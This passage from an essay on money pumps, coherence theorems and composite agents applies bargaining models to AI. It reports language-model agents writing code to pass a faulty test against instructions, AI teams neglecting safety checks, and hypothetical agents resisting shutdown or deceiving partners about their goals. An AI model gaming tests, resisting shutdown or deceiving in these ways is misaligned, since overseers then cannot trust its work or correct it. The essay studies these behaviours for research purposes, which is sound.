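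Gustafsson's arguments don't directly apply to such a couple, because they assume an agent whose preferences stay the same throughout. The philosopher Brian Hedden had objected to money-pump arguments by pointing out that two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma also end up with an outcome that is worse for both than another they could have reached. Gustafsson answers that the two players want different things, whereas the successive selves in a money pump all want the same thing and should be able to coordinate. Subagents with different aims are like Hedden's players in this respect.

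The pizza subagents who repair a lapse can be tested with a money pump, which is derived here from their game and is not a published result. Normally both go out (M, worth 2 to each). After a lapse, the pepperoni lover goes out alone for an evening (Q, worth 0 to the pepperoni lover and 3 to the mushroom lover). Suppose each evening's arrangement carries over to the next unless an outsider changes it. The outsider charges each subagent 0.1 for every change between M and Q, and can provoke a lapse by locking the pepperoni lover in.

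| Evening | What happens | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outsider provokes a lapse | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | The pair pays to swap M for Q | −0.1 | 2.9 |
| 3 | The pair pays to swap Q for M | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Total | | 4.8 | 4.8 |

Whether the pair pays depends on how it weights its members. If it weights them equally in normal times but gives the mushroom lover a weight of 3/4 during a repair, it values Q 0.25 more than M on the second evening and M 0.5 more than Q on the third. A myopic pair therefore pays both times if the fee is below 0.25. With a fee of 0.1, each subagent loses 0.2 per cycle, and the pair ends with the arrangement it began with.

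Three undisturbed evenings would have given each subagent 6, so each has lost 1.2. The lapse and the repair account for 1 of that, and the fees for the other 0.2. An outsider who charged nothing could therefore still cause most of the loss.

Over the second and third evenings, each subagent gets 4 if they refuse to pay. If they pay, the pepperoni lover gets 1.8 and the mushroom lover gets 4.8. Paying is better for the mushroom lover, so the pair hasn't chosen something worse for both, though someone who recorded only the arrangements and the fees would call it a sure loss. Both would prefer refusing only if each fee exceeded 0.5, and a pair with these weights stops paying well before that.

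### What each defence costs

A sophisticated pair that looks one evening ahead still pays. With δ = 0.9, on the repair evening it also counts the fee for returning to M, so Q costs it 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, which is less than 0.25. This much foresight stops the swap only if the fee is above about 0.13.

A pair that looks further ahead can see that paying gives the outsider a reason to provoke another lapse. If one refusal would end the provocations, the pair gives up only 0.15 tonight (the 0.25 it gains from Q, less the fee) and saves each subagent 1.2 in every later cycle. But refusing also cancels the penance. This does no harm if the mushroom lover can tell that someone locked the pepperoni lover in. If the mushroom lover can't tell, the pepperoni lover can stay in on purpose, blame the outsider and gain a unit each time. Once the subagents stop trusting each other, both stay in and get 1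 an evening, compared with an average of 1.6 for the pair that kept paying. The pair may be better off paying the outsider than giving up the penance that keeps it cooperating.

Vetoes stop the outsider more reliably but have the same drawback. The pepperoni lover would veto the swap from M to Q because it would drop from 2 to 0. Originally, it accepted the bad evening because refusing only postponed that evening and left it worse off. With a veto that leaves M in place, it gets 2 an evening for as long as it refuses, so a lapse no longer has any consequence. If the vetoes took effect during a repair, the mushroom lover would block the return to M and keep its 3.

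A resolute pair would plan on M every evening and keep to the plan on the repair evening. The mushroom lover would then give up the extra unit it is owed, and the pepperoni lover would again escape the penance. Thornley's policy works badly here too. If the pair took Q on the second evening, it turned down M when M carried no fees, so on the third evening the policy would require it to refuse M with the fees and stay at Q, although its equal weights again favour M. The proof that the policy never conflicts with a strict preference assumes that preferences don't change between choices, but the pair's preferences change with the phase.

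If the subagents have coins, they can use a fine instead of paying the outsider for Q. After the lapse, they keep M and the pepperoni lover pays the mushroom lover 1.5. Over the second and third evenings they get 2.5 and 5.5, compared with 1.8 and 4.8 when they paid the outsider. With δ = 0.9, a fine of 1.5 is within the range that works. Both would be better off with the fine, so subagents with coins who pay for Q pass up a sure gain.

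## What coherence arguments imply about advanced AI built from parts

Philosophers use money pumps to argue about what is rational. In AI safety, people also use them to predict how machines will behave, with an argument like this:

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected utility function is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
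3. Therefore, the choices of sufficiently advanced AI systems will fit an expected utility function.

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro sketched a coherence argument for expecting advanced AI to maximize utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed it. Its proponents often add that a utility maximizer would probably gather resources and resist being switched off. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still gives coherence theorems as one reason to expect utility maximizers, alongside training methods that reward an explicit objective. It also describes the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback.

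### Is there a coherence theorem?

Elliott Thornley objected in 2023 that nobody had proved the first premise. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about dominated strategies, and neither is Leonard Savage's, which derives an agent's probabilities as well as its utilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. But they constrain only beliefs, and an agent with consistent beliefs can still have incomplete preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, because it shows that undominated policies maximize expected utility. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it can't show that an agent must have them.

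That leaves money-pump arguments, which need assumptions about how agents choose. Thornley's policy of never choosing an option worse than one already turned down stops the money pumps for completeness, and Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. For continuity, Gustafsson finds only an argument that is almost a money pump. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be foolish, but it isn't a sure loss, because paying always reduces the risk slightly.

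Some readers replied to Thornley that a weaker theorem might hold for preferences that are transitive but incomplete. Another reader pointed out that a powerful agent with incomplete preferences could follow a policy like Thornley's and still satisfy its preferences in ways that harm people. If so, refuting the argument for coherence doesn't show that advanced AI is safe.

### Will advanced AI avoid exploitation?

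The usual argument for the second premise is that developers, market selection and AI systems that help build other AI systems will all push towards competence, and exploitable agents are less competent. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that this pressure will make AI systems fully unexploitable. Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet these companies survive fierce competition. Democracies also survive, though they change course when a new party takes office. Either exploitation of this kind is rare, or the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

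To run a money pump, a trader has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. There are usually easier ways to take advantage of someone. A fraudster can lie to people, and a well-informed investor can profit from their ignorance, even if the victims' preferences are coherent. Developers might therefore protect a system better by teaching it about finance than by making it satisfy the axioms. Coherence also takes computation, and an AI system might have reason not to build it into a successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and builds a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, even though its maker prefers C.

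*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much a trader could gain from one kind of inconsistency, in which a system's current probabilities differ from the average of those it expects to assign after seeing more evidence. If D is the largest such difference for any event, the trader can be certain of taking at most D/(1 + D) of the system's initial wealth. That is about 1 percent if D is 0.01, 9 percent if D is 0.1 and a third if D is 0.5. The result concerns beliefs, but it illustrates why a system may face little pressure to remove small inconsistencies.

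Bales settles for a weaker claim, that considerations of exploitability will push AI systems towards coherence, mainly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious risk. AI Impacts lists four conditions for such pressure to change an agent that nobody else is modifying:

- It can detect the inconsistency.
- The likely loss is large enough to matter to it.
- The prospect of loss motivates it to become more coherent.
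- It can alter its own preferences.

Even the third condition can fail. An agent that pays to trade in a circle liked every trade it made, so it might conclude that the money was well spent.

The argument also works only if the utility function is restricted, because any behaviour fits some function over whole histories. Bales suggests looking for a restriction in current training methods, or assuming that simple functions are more likely. For example, a system that scored a point for every chess game won, with no limit on when, where or how many, would have reason to acquire resources and keep running. But this prediction relies mostly on knowing the system's goal, and much less on knowing that the system is coherent.

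### Losses that no subagent can end alone

A composite agent may be unable to avoid a loss that all its subagents notice. In the prison with a hundred thermostats, every prisoner would prefer 30 degrees to 99, but any prisoner who turns down a dial alone triggers a round at 100. The second premise assumes that an agent that sees a better plan can adopt it. A composite agent can do so only if its subagents can switch together and then keep to the new plan.

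Subagents may also have to accept losses to an exploiter to keep something valuable. The pizza subagents who paid an outsider on repair evenings lost 0.2 each per cycle, but refusing could have ended the penance that kept them cooperating. AI Impacts compares an incoherent agent to two people who want to go to different places and keep taking the wheel from each other. They would travel further if one of them always drove, but that doesn't give the other a reason to give up the wheel.

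In the peppers and mushrooms case, Soares answered that capable agents will find a way to commit themselves. Software can do this in some ways that people can't.

### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses a move, and in equilibrium neither player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program goes out for the other's topping if the two programs are identical and stays in otherwise. Two copies cooperate even if they meet only once, because if either player submits a different program, the other player's program stays in.

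Such programs could also enforce John and David's contract when only one offer remains. John and David would have to submit their programs before learning which pizza they will hold, and could not edit them later. If John's program broke his promise, David's program would veto as David did before the contract, and John's expected utility would be 1.8 instead of 1.9.

A program that cooperates only with an identical program is fragile, because one extra space in the code makes both subagents stay in. A more robust program cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. In the pizza game, a subagent that always stays in against this program gets 1 + 2ε on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With ε = 0.1, two such programs finish after an average of nine nested simulations. Another design cooperates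 if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that two programs of this kind cooperate.

However, readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that every equilibrium of the original game in which players don't randomize is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, because those programs can ignore the code they read. The folk theorem for program equilibrium also allows nearly the same wide range of payoffs as the one for repeated games.

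Readable code can even make everyone worse off. Suppose the hundred prisoners play only once, and each submits a program that chooses 99 if all the programs are identical and 100 otherwise. If one prisoner submits a program that chooses 30 instead, the others choose 100 and the temperature is 99.3 degrees, so nobody gains by deviating. If they couldn't read each other's programs, they would all choose 30.

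Early attempts to use these ideas had little success. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), entrants in a 2013 tournament found analysing code so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) reports that language models can now write programs that parse an opponent's code and adapt to it. But *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* also describes a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in games played once.

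Teams of AI agents already negotiate without proofs. *SCARCE* (2026), a study of coding agents that bargain over scarce slots, describes agents that give up a better option to honour a coalition. It also describes agents that sacrifice less by presenting a bid they were losing anyway as a concession. The other agents can't easily check such a claim.

### Ngo's exchange with critics

Subagents could commit themselves more thoroughly by merging into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, argued in 2025 that this is less attractive than it looks. Suppose Alice and Bob each care only about how many cakes they get, and value each additional cake as much as the last. If the merged agent weights their utilities unequally, whoever has more weight gets all the cakes. If the weights are equal, the agent is indifferent to who gets them, so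 the slightest incentive could make it take all of one person's cakes.

One critic replied that Alice and Bob might be happy with this arrangement. Suppose their resources can make either ten cakes for one of them or eight for the other, and each is equally likely to be the one who could get ten. An agent that gives them equal weights gives everything to that person, so each expects five cakes. If they always divided the resources equally, each would expect only 4.5. Ngo accepted the point about idealized bargaining but thought the arrangement would fail under more realistic conditions, because whoever ended up with nothing would want to back out.

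Another critic argued from Pareto efficiency that two agents shouldn't choose a merger if a different one would leave them both better off. The efficient mergers are those that maximize a weighted sum of their utilities, perhaps after a coin toss to choose the weights. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. Their choices may conflict if they can't consult each other first. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while taking the other's interests into account. But the spouse who gives up power has no guarantee that the other will keep doing this, so both may prefer to keep some power even though this is less efficient.

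The two sides disagree about which alternatives to compare a merger with. The critic includes every policy that the pair could carry out if something enforced it, while Ngo includes only policies that the agents can trust each other to follow. The pizza subagents who couldn't see each other's trips were limited to policies of the second kind, and averaged 1.75 an evening instead of 2.

A third critic proposed secure joint construction to create trust. Two AI systems watch a new machine being built, so that both know what code it runs. One then hands its resources to the new machine and shuts down. Ngo objected that this works only if the code contains a utility function that the other system can read. Watching engineers copy a neural network wouldn't reveal the network's goals.

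Ngo also saw an incentive to cheat. An agent might claim it gets very angry without a larger share of cake, then build a successor for which this is true. The critic suggested basing the deal on the agent's original goals, which the other side could work out from records of its training. Ngo doubted this would be easy, because an agent can put as much intelligence into deception as its partner puts into detecting it. Another commenter thought AI systems might develop ways to verifiably reveal their internals to each other. This would solve the problem, but it requires much better tools for understanding neural networks than joint construction alone provides.

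The same critic worried that agents with simple, explicit utility functions would merge easily and outcompete the rest, pushing others to simplify their own goals too soon. Ngo thought it matters more whether others can understand an agent's goals. Companies merge partly because they can agree on shareholder value, and royal marriages once united countries by reducing each country's interests to those of its rulers. Ngo was more hopeful than the critic about avoiding the pressure to simplify, because most existing agents don't want their goals simplified and could coordinate to prevent it.

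### Coalitional agency

Ngo proposes that instead of merging, subagents bargain over a procedure for making decisions, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each subagent does best by following it. Ngo suggests combining the subagents' beliefs through a prediction market and letting them bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward. They would settle disagreements about values by random ballot, which picks each subagent's favourite option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Ngo calls this coalitional agency and describes the idea as vague and tentative.

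Honest voting can leave every subagent worse off than a compromise would. Suppose two subagents have equal votes. Each has a favourite option worth 10 to itself and nothing to the other, and a compromise is worth 9 to both. If they vote for their favourites, each favourite wins half the time and each subagent gets 5 on average. If they vote repeatedly and can see each other's ballots, they can both vote for the compromise and threaten to go back to their favourites if the other defects. A subagent that defects gains 0.5 once and then loses 4 in every later vote, so the agreement is stable if the discount factor δ is at least 1/9. But the composite's choices then depend on its past again. A commenter noticed a similar problem with the auctions, where a subagent might overbid to mislead the others and profit later.

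In the earlier post *Coalitional agency*, Ngo asks what would make agreements between subagents binding without outside enforcement, and tentatively answers that an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has no reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. This resembles Ainslie's account of personal rules. Ngo's answer is less helpful for subagents that exist at the same time, because one of them can break a promise to another and still expect its own later selves to keep its commitments.

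If agreements are binding, whether all the agents merge can depend on how they share the gains. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) models agents that combine step by step. If merging brings long-run gains and the agents divide the long-term surplus instead of each period's surplus, n agents form a single coalition within n − 1 moves. But the side payments grow roughly as 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor, so they are about ten times as large at δ = 0.99 as at 0.9. And if any member can end an agreement alone, dividing the long-term surplus doesn't guarantee a full merger.

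### Who would push a composite towards coherence?

Designers can change the rules under which the subagents deal with each other, for example by removing a veto or giving them a currency. But AI Impacts points out that designers mainly want a system whose preferences match their own, and it is unclear whether coherence gives them any further motive. In a neural network, designers would first have to find the subagents. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* suggests that identifying them might allow precise interventions.

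Training may be the strongest source of pressure because it can change every part at once. If one reward scores the whole system, an update can turn down all hundred dials together, so no subagent has to go first. If each part learns from its own reward, training may instead lead the parts into an equilibrium that is bad for all of them. One of Ngo's critics argued that evolution favours cooperation more strongly among the parts of a body than among the members of a community, because the parts survive or die together. The critic expected the same within language models, since developers usually train them one at a time. But training corrects only what affects the reward, so if two subagents cooperate throughout training because of a threat that neither carries out, the threat can remain.

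Competition depends on a system's overall performance, so it may drive out a composite system that wastes a lot, but one that wastes a little and does everything else well can survive, as a company can when its board has cyclic preferences. A trader who discovers a money pump even has a reason to keep the exploited system incoherent.

Subagents care about their own shares, so they may resist a merger that would remove waste if it also threatened their goals or influence. In Ngo's earlier post, a subagent that shares human goals might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never does.

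### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Some proposals for keeping AI under control depend on resisting these pressures. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, wants to train agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. If such an agent had complete preferences, it would have to value a long course of events and a short one exactly equally, and any small improvement to either would break the tie. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences between courses of events of the same length but not between those of different lengths. In training, the agent gets less reward if it keeps choosing the same length, and it can't see or remember which lengths it chose before.

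For example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow shutdown or spend a paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it allows shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown is better for both times, so the agent allows it.

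*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies the shutdown problem using a game in which a machine tries to satisfy human preferences. It requires preferences about shutdown to be independent of preferences about everything else.

A commenter suggested thinking of Thornley's agent as a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time. A bargain between the members could undermine the proposal. Suppose there are two members, early and late, and each scores an action by multiplying the paperclips made if shutdown comes at its time by the probability of that time. The early member scores allowing shutdown at 0.9 and resisting it at 0, while the late member scores them at 0.3 and 1.8. The early member can veto resistance, but if the two merge with equal weights, resisting scores 1.8 in total and allowing only 1.2. The merger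 would make the agent more coherent, but it would also make it resist shutdown. Thornley's agent avoids this because it ignores the probabilities of the shutdown times, so both members prefer to allow shutdown. A trained network may not contain such a committee, but a composite built from real subagents might.

Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, so money pumps give it no reason to complete its preferences. Philosophers may call sticking to the plan irrational, but for engineering purposes it only matters whether an agent can be built to do it.

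A critic of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* worried that an agent with preference gaps might decide at the start to ensure either that someone presses the shutdown button or that nobody does, and then defend that choice against its operators. Thornley addresses a similar concern in a later paper, arguing that a competent agent always considers every shutdown time possible, so its actions only change the probabilities, and it won't sacrifice anything to change them. This guarantee applies only when resisting shutdown requires the agent to sacrifice something.

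Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether such agents are necessary or useful. If an agent cares about what people want, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so the agent may comply without any special training. Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on a small grid where pressing a button made the game longer. The agents learned to choose randomly between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in each.

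Thorstad points out that an agent trained to be neutral between short and long games chooses randomly between them even when the long game is much more valuable. If the short game offers one coin and the long game a hundred, the agent averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent gets 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. It gives developers a reason to train the neutrality away, even if nobody tries to exploit the agent with a money pump.

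## What tests of households and AI systems have found

Most of the composite agents that theorists study are hypothetical. Households are a useful real case because we know who the members are and can see what they buy.

### Couples with two discount factors

In *Consume now or later?*, Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) used spending diaries that the Spanish statistics office collected between 1985 and 1997. The diaries covered 2,083 married couples, each for four consecutive quarters, and the study sorted their purchases into eight categories such as food, clothing, restaurants and petrol. The researchers first tested whether each couple's purchases could have come from one person with a stable utility function and a constant discount factor β. Their test uses Afriat's inequalities, except that the value of an extra dollar, λᵏ, must equal 1/βᵏ⁻¹ in quarter k rather than vary freely between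 purchases. They converted all prices to their value in the first quarter.

Only 14 percent of couples passed. The test is demanding, but random purchases pass it about as often. Allowing for errors in the recorded prices or quantities hardly improved the fit. Single people did better, with a pass rate among 189 of them that was 14 percentage points higher than for random purchases.

Adams and colleagues then treated each couple as two people with separate utility functions and discount factors, whose relative weight in decisions stayed fixed. This time 97 percent of couples passed. In a third version, both spouses had the same discount factor, but their relative weight could change between quarters.

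| What the test allows | Couples that pass | Random purchases that pass | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discount factor, fixed weights | 14% | 15% | −1 |
| Two discount factors, fixed weights | 97% | 41% | 57 |
| One discount factor, one change of weights | 63% | 67% | −4 |
| One discount factor, two changes | 91% | 93% | −2 |
| One discount factor, three changes | 98% | 99% | 0 |

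About three-quarters of the couples that pass the two-person test need only a small difference in patience to pass, with quarterly discount factors no more than 0.02 apart. They resemble Constantine and Patience when those two keep to their original plan.

The difference of 57 points somewhat overstates how well the two-person model did. The test allowed each couple any gap between the spouses' discount factors up to 0.1, but when it compared a passing couple with random purchases, it allowed those purchases only the smallest gap the couple had needed. The survey also didn't record which spouse consumed what, so the model could divide food or clothing between them in whatever way fitted best. The model also assumes that couples foresaw prices and could borrow freely. The economist Maurizio Mazzocco had rejected the same model in 2007, using a method that assumes particular forms for the utility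 functions.

If spouses punished each other or renegotiated, their weights should change, but this survey can't detect such changes. With four quarters of data and up to three changes allowed, almost any purchases fit the model. Adams and colleagues didn't know when either spouse's prospects outside the marriage improved, so they had to try every possible set of dates for the changes.

### Utility functions fitted to language models

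If a language model has parts with their own aims, those parts are much harder to identify than the spouses in a household. Researchers have mostly studied whether the model as a whole is coherent. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between pairs of statements about the world. They concluded that a utility function describes the choices well, and that larger, more capable models are more coherent.

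Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models and checked whether the preferences carried over to other behaviour. The models chose between outcomes such as saving a certain number of people from one country or another. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices not used in the fitting. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low.

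Other language models judged the entries without seeing the prizes. Excluding ties, these judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6 percent. The prize made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Urging the models to do well improved their entries in 25 of the 28, which shows that the judges could distinguish better work. The models also responded somewhat to the prizes, since they wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful.

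A fitted utility function can therefore predict a model's answers to new questions of the same kind but provide little information about what the model will work for. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier models, and a preference that has no effect on essay writing might still affect other behaviour.

Even when models are forced to choose, how coherent their choices are depends on the test. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) turned each of 100 statements used by Mazeika and colleagues into a ladder of seven statements, changing one feature so that every step is better than the last. A model that prefers a higher step to a lower one should choose the higher step over any third statement at least as often as it chooses the lower step over that statement. Ajayi and colleagues compared each step with 30 other statements, 20 times each.

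When the models compared two steps directly, they picked the better one 97 percent of the time. But when they compared the steps with a third statement, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences rose without a dip. This share ranged from 10 percent, for a model trained only to predict text, to 80 percent, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The measure is strict because a single choice out of twenty can cause a dip. Most of the sequences did rise overall. Dips were most common on personal freedom and religion.

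Larger models didn't reliably score higher. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 59 percent and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74 percent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models tested by 17 to 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score by 9 points.

Models look more consistent when the options are simpler. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described only by expected return and risk. The models' choices were transitive, or very nearly so. But how strongly a model favoured an investment could depend on its place in the list and on whether the list included a third, clearly worse investment. These shifts change the model's choice mainly when two investments are almost equally attractive. A model can then fail the same removal test as the three subagents who vote on the dean's contracts.

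Asking for amounts of money exposes larger inconsistencies. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), six models estimated what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay $400 for one flight and $300 for another, and both cost $250. If asked how much the price of the better flight could rise before the person was indifferent between them, the model should answer $100. Ford and colleagues averaged repeated answers to reduce random variation, then found the dollar values that best fit them all. Large disagreements remained, particularly between these two kinds of question. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person whichever item they buy, and it concerns a model's estimates of someone else's preferences.

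A simple preference can also look like no preference in a test. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they could take one, two or three points. One choice also had a consequence for the model, such as shutdown, more human oversight or free time, with an intensity from 0 to 10. Mikaelson and colleagues classified 5 of the 48 combinations of model and consequence as showing meaningful coherence and 26 as showing no trade-off. But a model that takes three points whatever the consequence also makes no trade-off, even though it maximizes a very simple utility function.

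### Noise and visible histories

Some of the inconsistency in AI systems is random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models attempt the same tasks many times and divided the models' errors into bias, the error of a model's average answer, and variance, the scatter of its attempts around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of total error due to variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors have no consistent direction scores 1.

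Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Even on the same science question, longer attempts varied more than shorter ones but were about as accurate. As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest.

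A model can improve and still get a higher score. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 3 to 2, total error drops from 12 to 3, but the share due to variance rises from a quarter to two-thirds. The score also measures something different from having a single utility function, since a model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would score 0. Each attempt started afresh, so the variation between attempts can't be a response to what the model did in earlier ones.

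Showing a model its own past choices can make its later choices depend on them. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices. When the probabilities were equal, five of the six models switched letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive choices, compared with the 50 percent expected from a fair coin. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48. When one letter had a stated probability of one-third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of the 48 sequences.

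The options and the instructions are the same every time, yet the choice depends on the past. An observer could predict it by keeping a small tally, as with two subagents who owe each other favours, but here the models are filling a quota, with no debt or punishment involved. When Foster gave them a random number generator, they followed the stated probabilities closely.

### Teams of AI agents

In a team of AI agents, an experimenter can watch each member separately and change what it sees. Vaid did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). The agents solved programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass this test, but agents working alone cheated this way 7 percent of the time. In teams, a shared file showed what teammates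 had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

The effect of one accepted cheat varied between models. It raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test every time. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated.

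Vaid also tested whether the effect lasted by giving agents a new problem and an empty file. Of the agents that had already seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated, compared with 32 percent of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate was 39 percent, so the effect persisted mostly through the conversation itself.

Like subagents in a punishment phase, these teams behave differently after different histories even though the models inside them don't change. But nobody in Vaid's experiments punishes an honest agent or rewards a cheat's accomplice. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, or that they learn from it a method that passes the test. Telling a single agent with no teammates that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests also raised cheating, from 4 to 30 cases out of 68.

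Teams can also make different trade-offs from their members. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. A program that stayed within budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

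With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Members of teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem or treat it as someone else's job. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one programmer in charge of safety.

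All the members of such a team have the same goals, so the result can be explained without a bargain between conflicting aims. The team might even be coherent, since one could describe it as an agent that puts less weight on missed cases. But an observer who had estimated that weight from a single agent would predict the team's choices badly.

*Worse Together* (2026), by Paliskara and colleagues, comes closer to testing a composite with conflicting aims. It compares separate agents, each serving a different user, with a single agent that coordinates everything when the users' requests compete for shared resources. In four simulated settings, the groups did worse when each user had a separate agent. A central coordinator can weigh all the users' interests at once, much like the single maximizer in Harsanyi's formula. The separate agents might do worse because they are in a bad equilibrium,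 communicate poorly, or don't know what the other users need. The group's result alone doesn't distinguish these explanations.

### A test for bargaining subagents

None of these findings is evidence of subagents in equilibrium, because an agent can also be inconsistent if it makes random errors, reacts to the order of a list, fills a quota or copies its neighbours. Consistent behaviour doesn't rule out bargaining subagents or count as evidence against them, since two subagents that never lapse may keep making the same choice.

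A better test would keep the options the same, vary the record of conflict between the subagents, and predict in advance how the agent's behaviour will change and when it will return to normal. The version below is a proposal based on the pizza subagents, not a published experiment.

Let many identical pairs play until they cooperate steadily. In half of them, make the pepperoni lover miss a trip in a way that looks deliberate. In the other half, lock the pepperoni lover in and let both subagents know it. Everything else stays the same, including the number of missed trips. The rival explanations then predict different things:

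| Explanation | After a deliberate lapse | After a known lock-in | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penance | The pepperoni lover goes out alone | Both go out | Both go out once the penance is done |
| Evening out the trips | The pepperoni lover goes out alone | The pepperoni lover goes out alone | Both go out |
| Copying | The mushroom lover stays in more often | The mushroom lover stays in more often | Missed trips may spread |
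| Random errors | No particular change | No particular change | No particular change |

This test needs few pairs if the effect is clear. Suppose the experimenter randomly assigns six of twelve pairs to each condition, and the pepperoni lover goes out alone in all six pairs with a deliberate lapse and in none of the others. If the reason for the missed trip made no difference, the chance of that pattern would be 1 in 924.

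The return to normal is a separate prediction. If the experimenter prevents the pepperoni lover's penance on the first evening, it should still be due on the second. If the two use the grim trigger, they should never return to normal. A renegotiation would also last longer than a penance. In the model of household bargaining that Adams and colleagues took from Mazzocco, a spouse who would otherwise leave gets more weight, and the new weights remain until either spouse would again prefer to leave. With a longer survey and independent records of job offers or separations, researchers could look for this difference in real couples.

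Changing the payoffs would show whether the subagents respond to incentives. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the experimenter raises the payoff for staying in while the other goes out from 3 to 3.9. A lapse then gains 1.9, but one evening of penance takes away only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so subagents that rely on penance would need to make it last two evenings. If the experimenter instead tells them that the chance of another evening is below one-half, no threat can sustain cooperation, and both should start staying in, though they may need time to learn the new arrangement.

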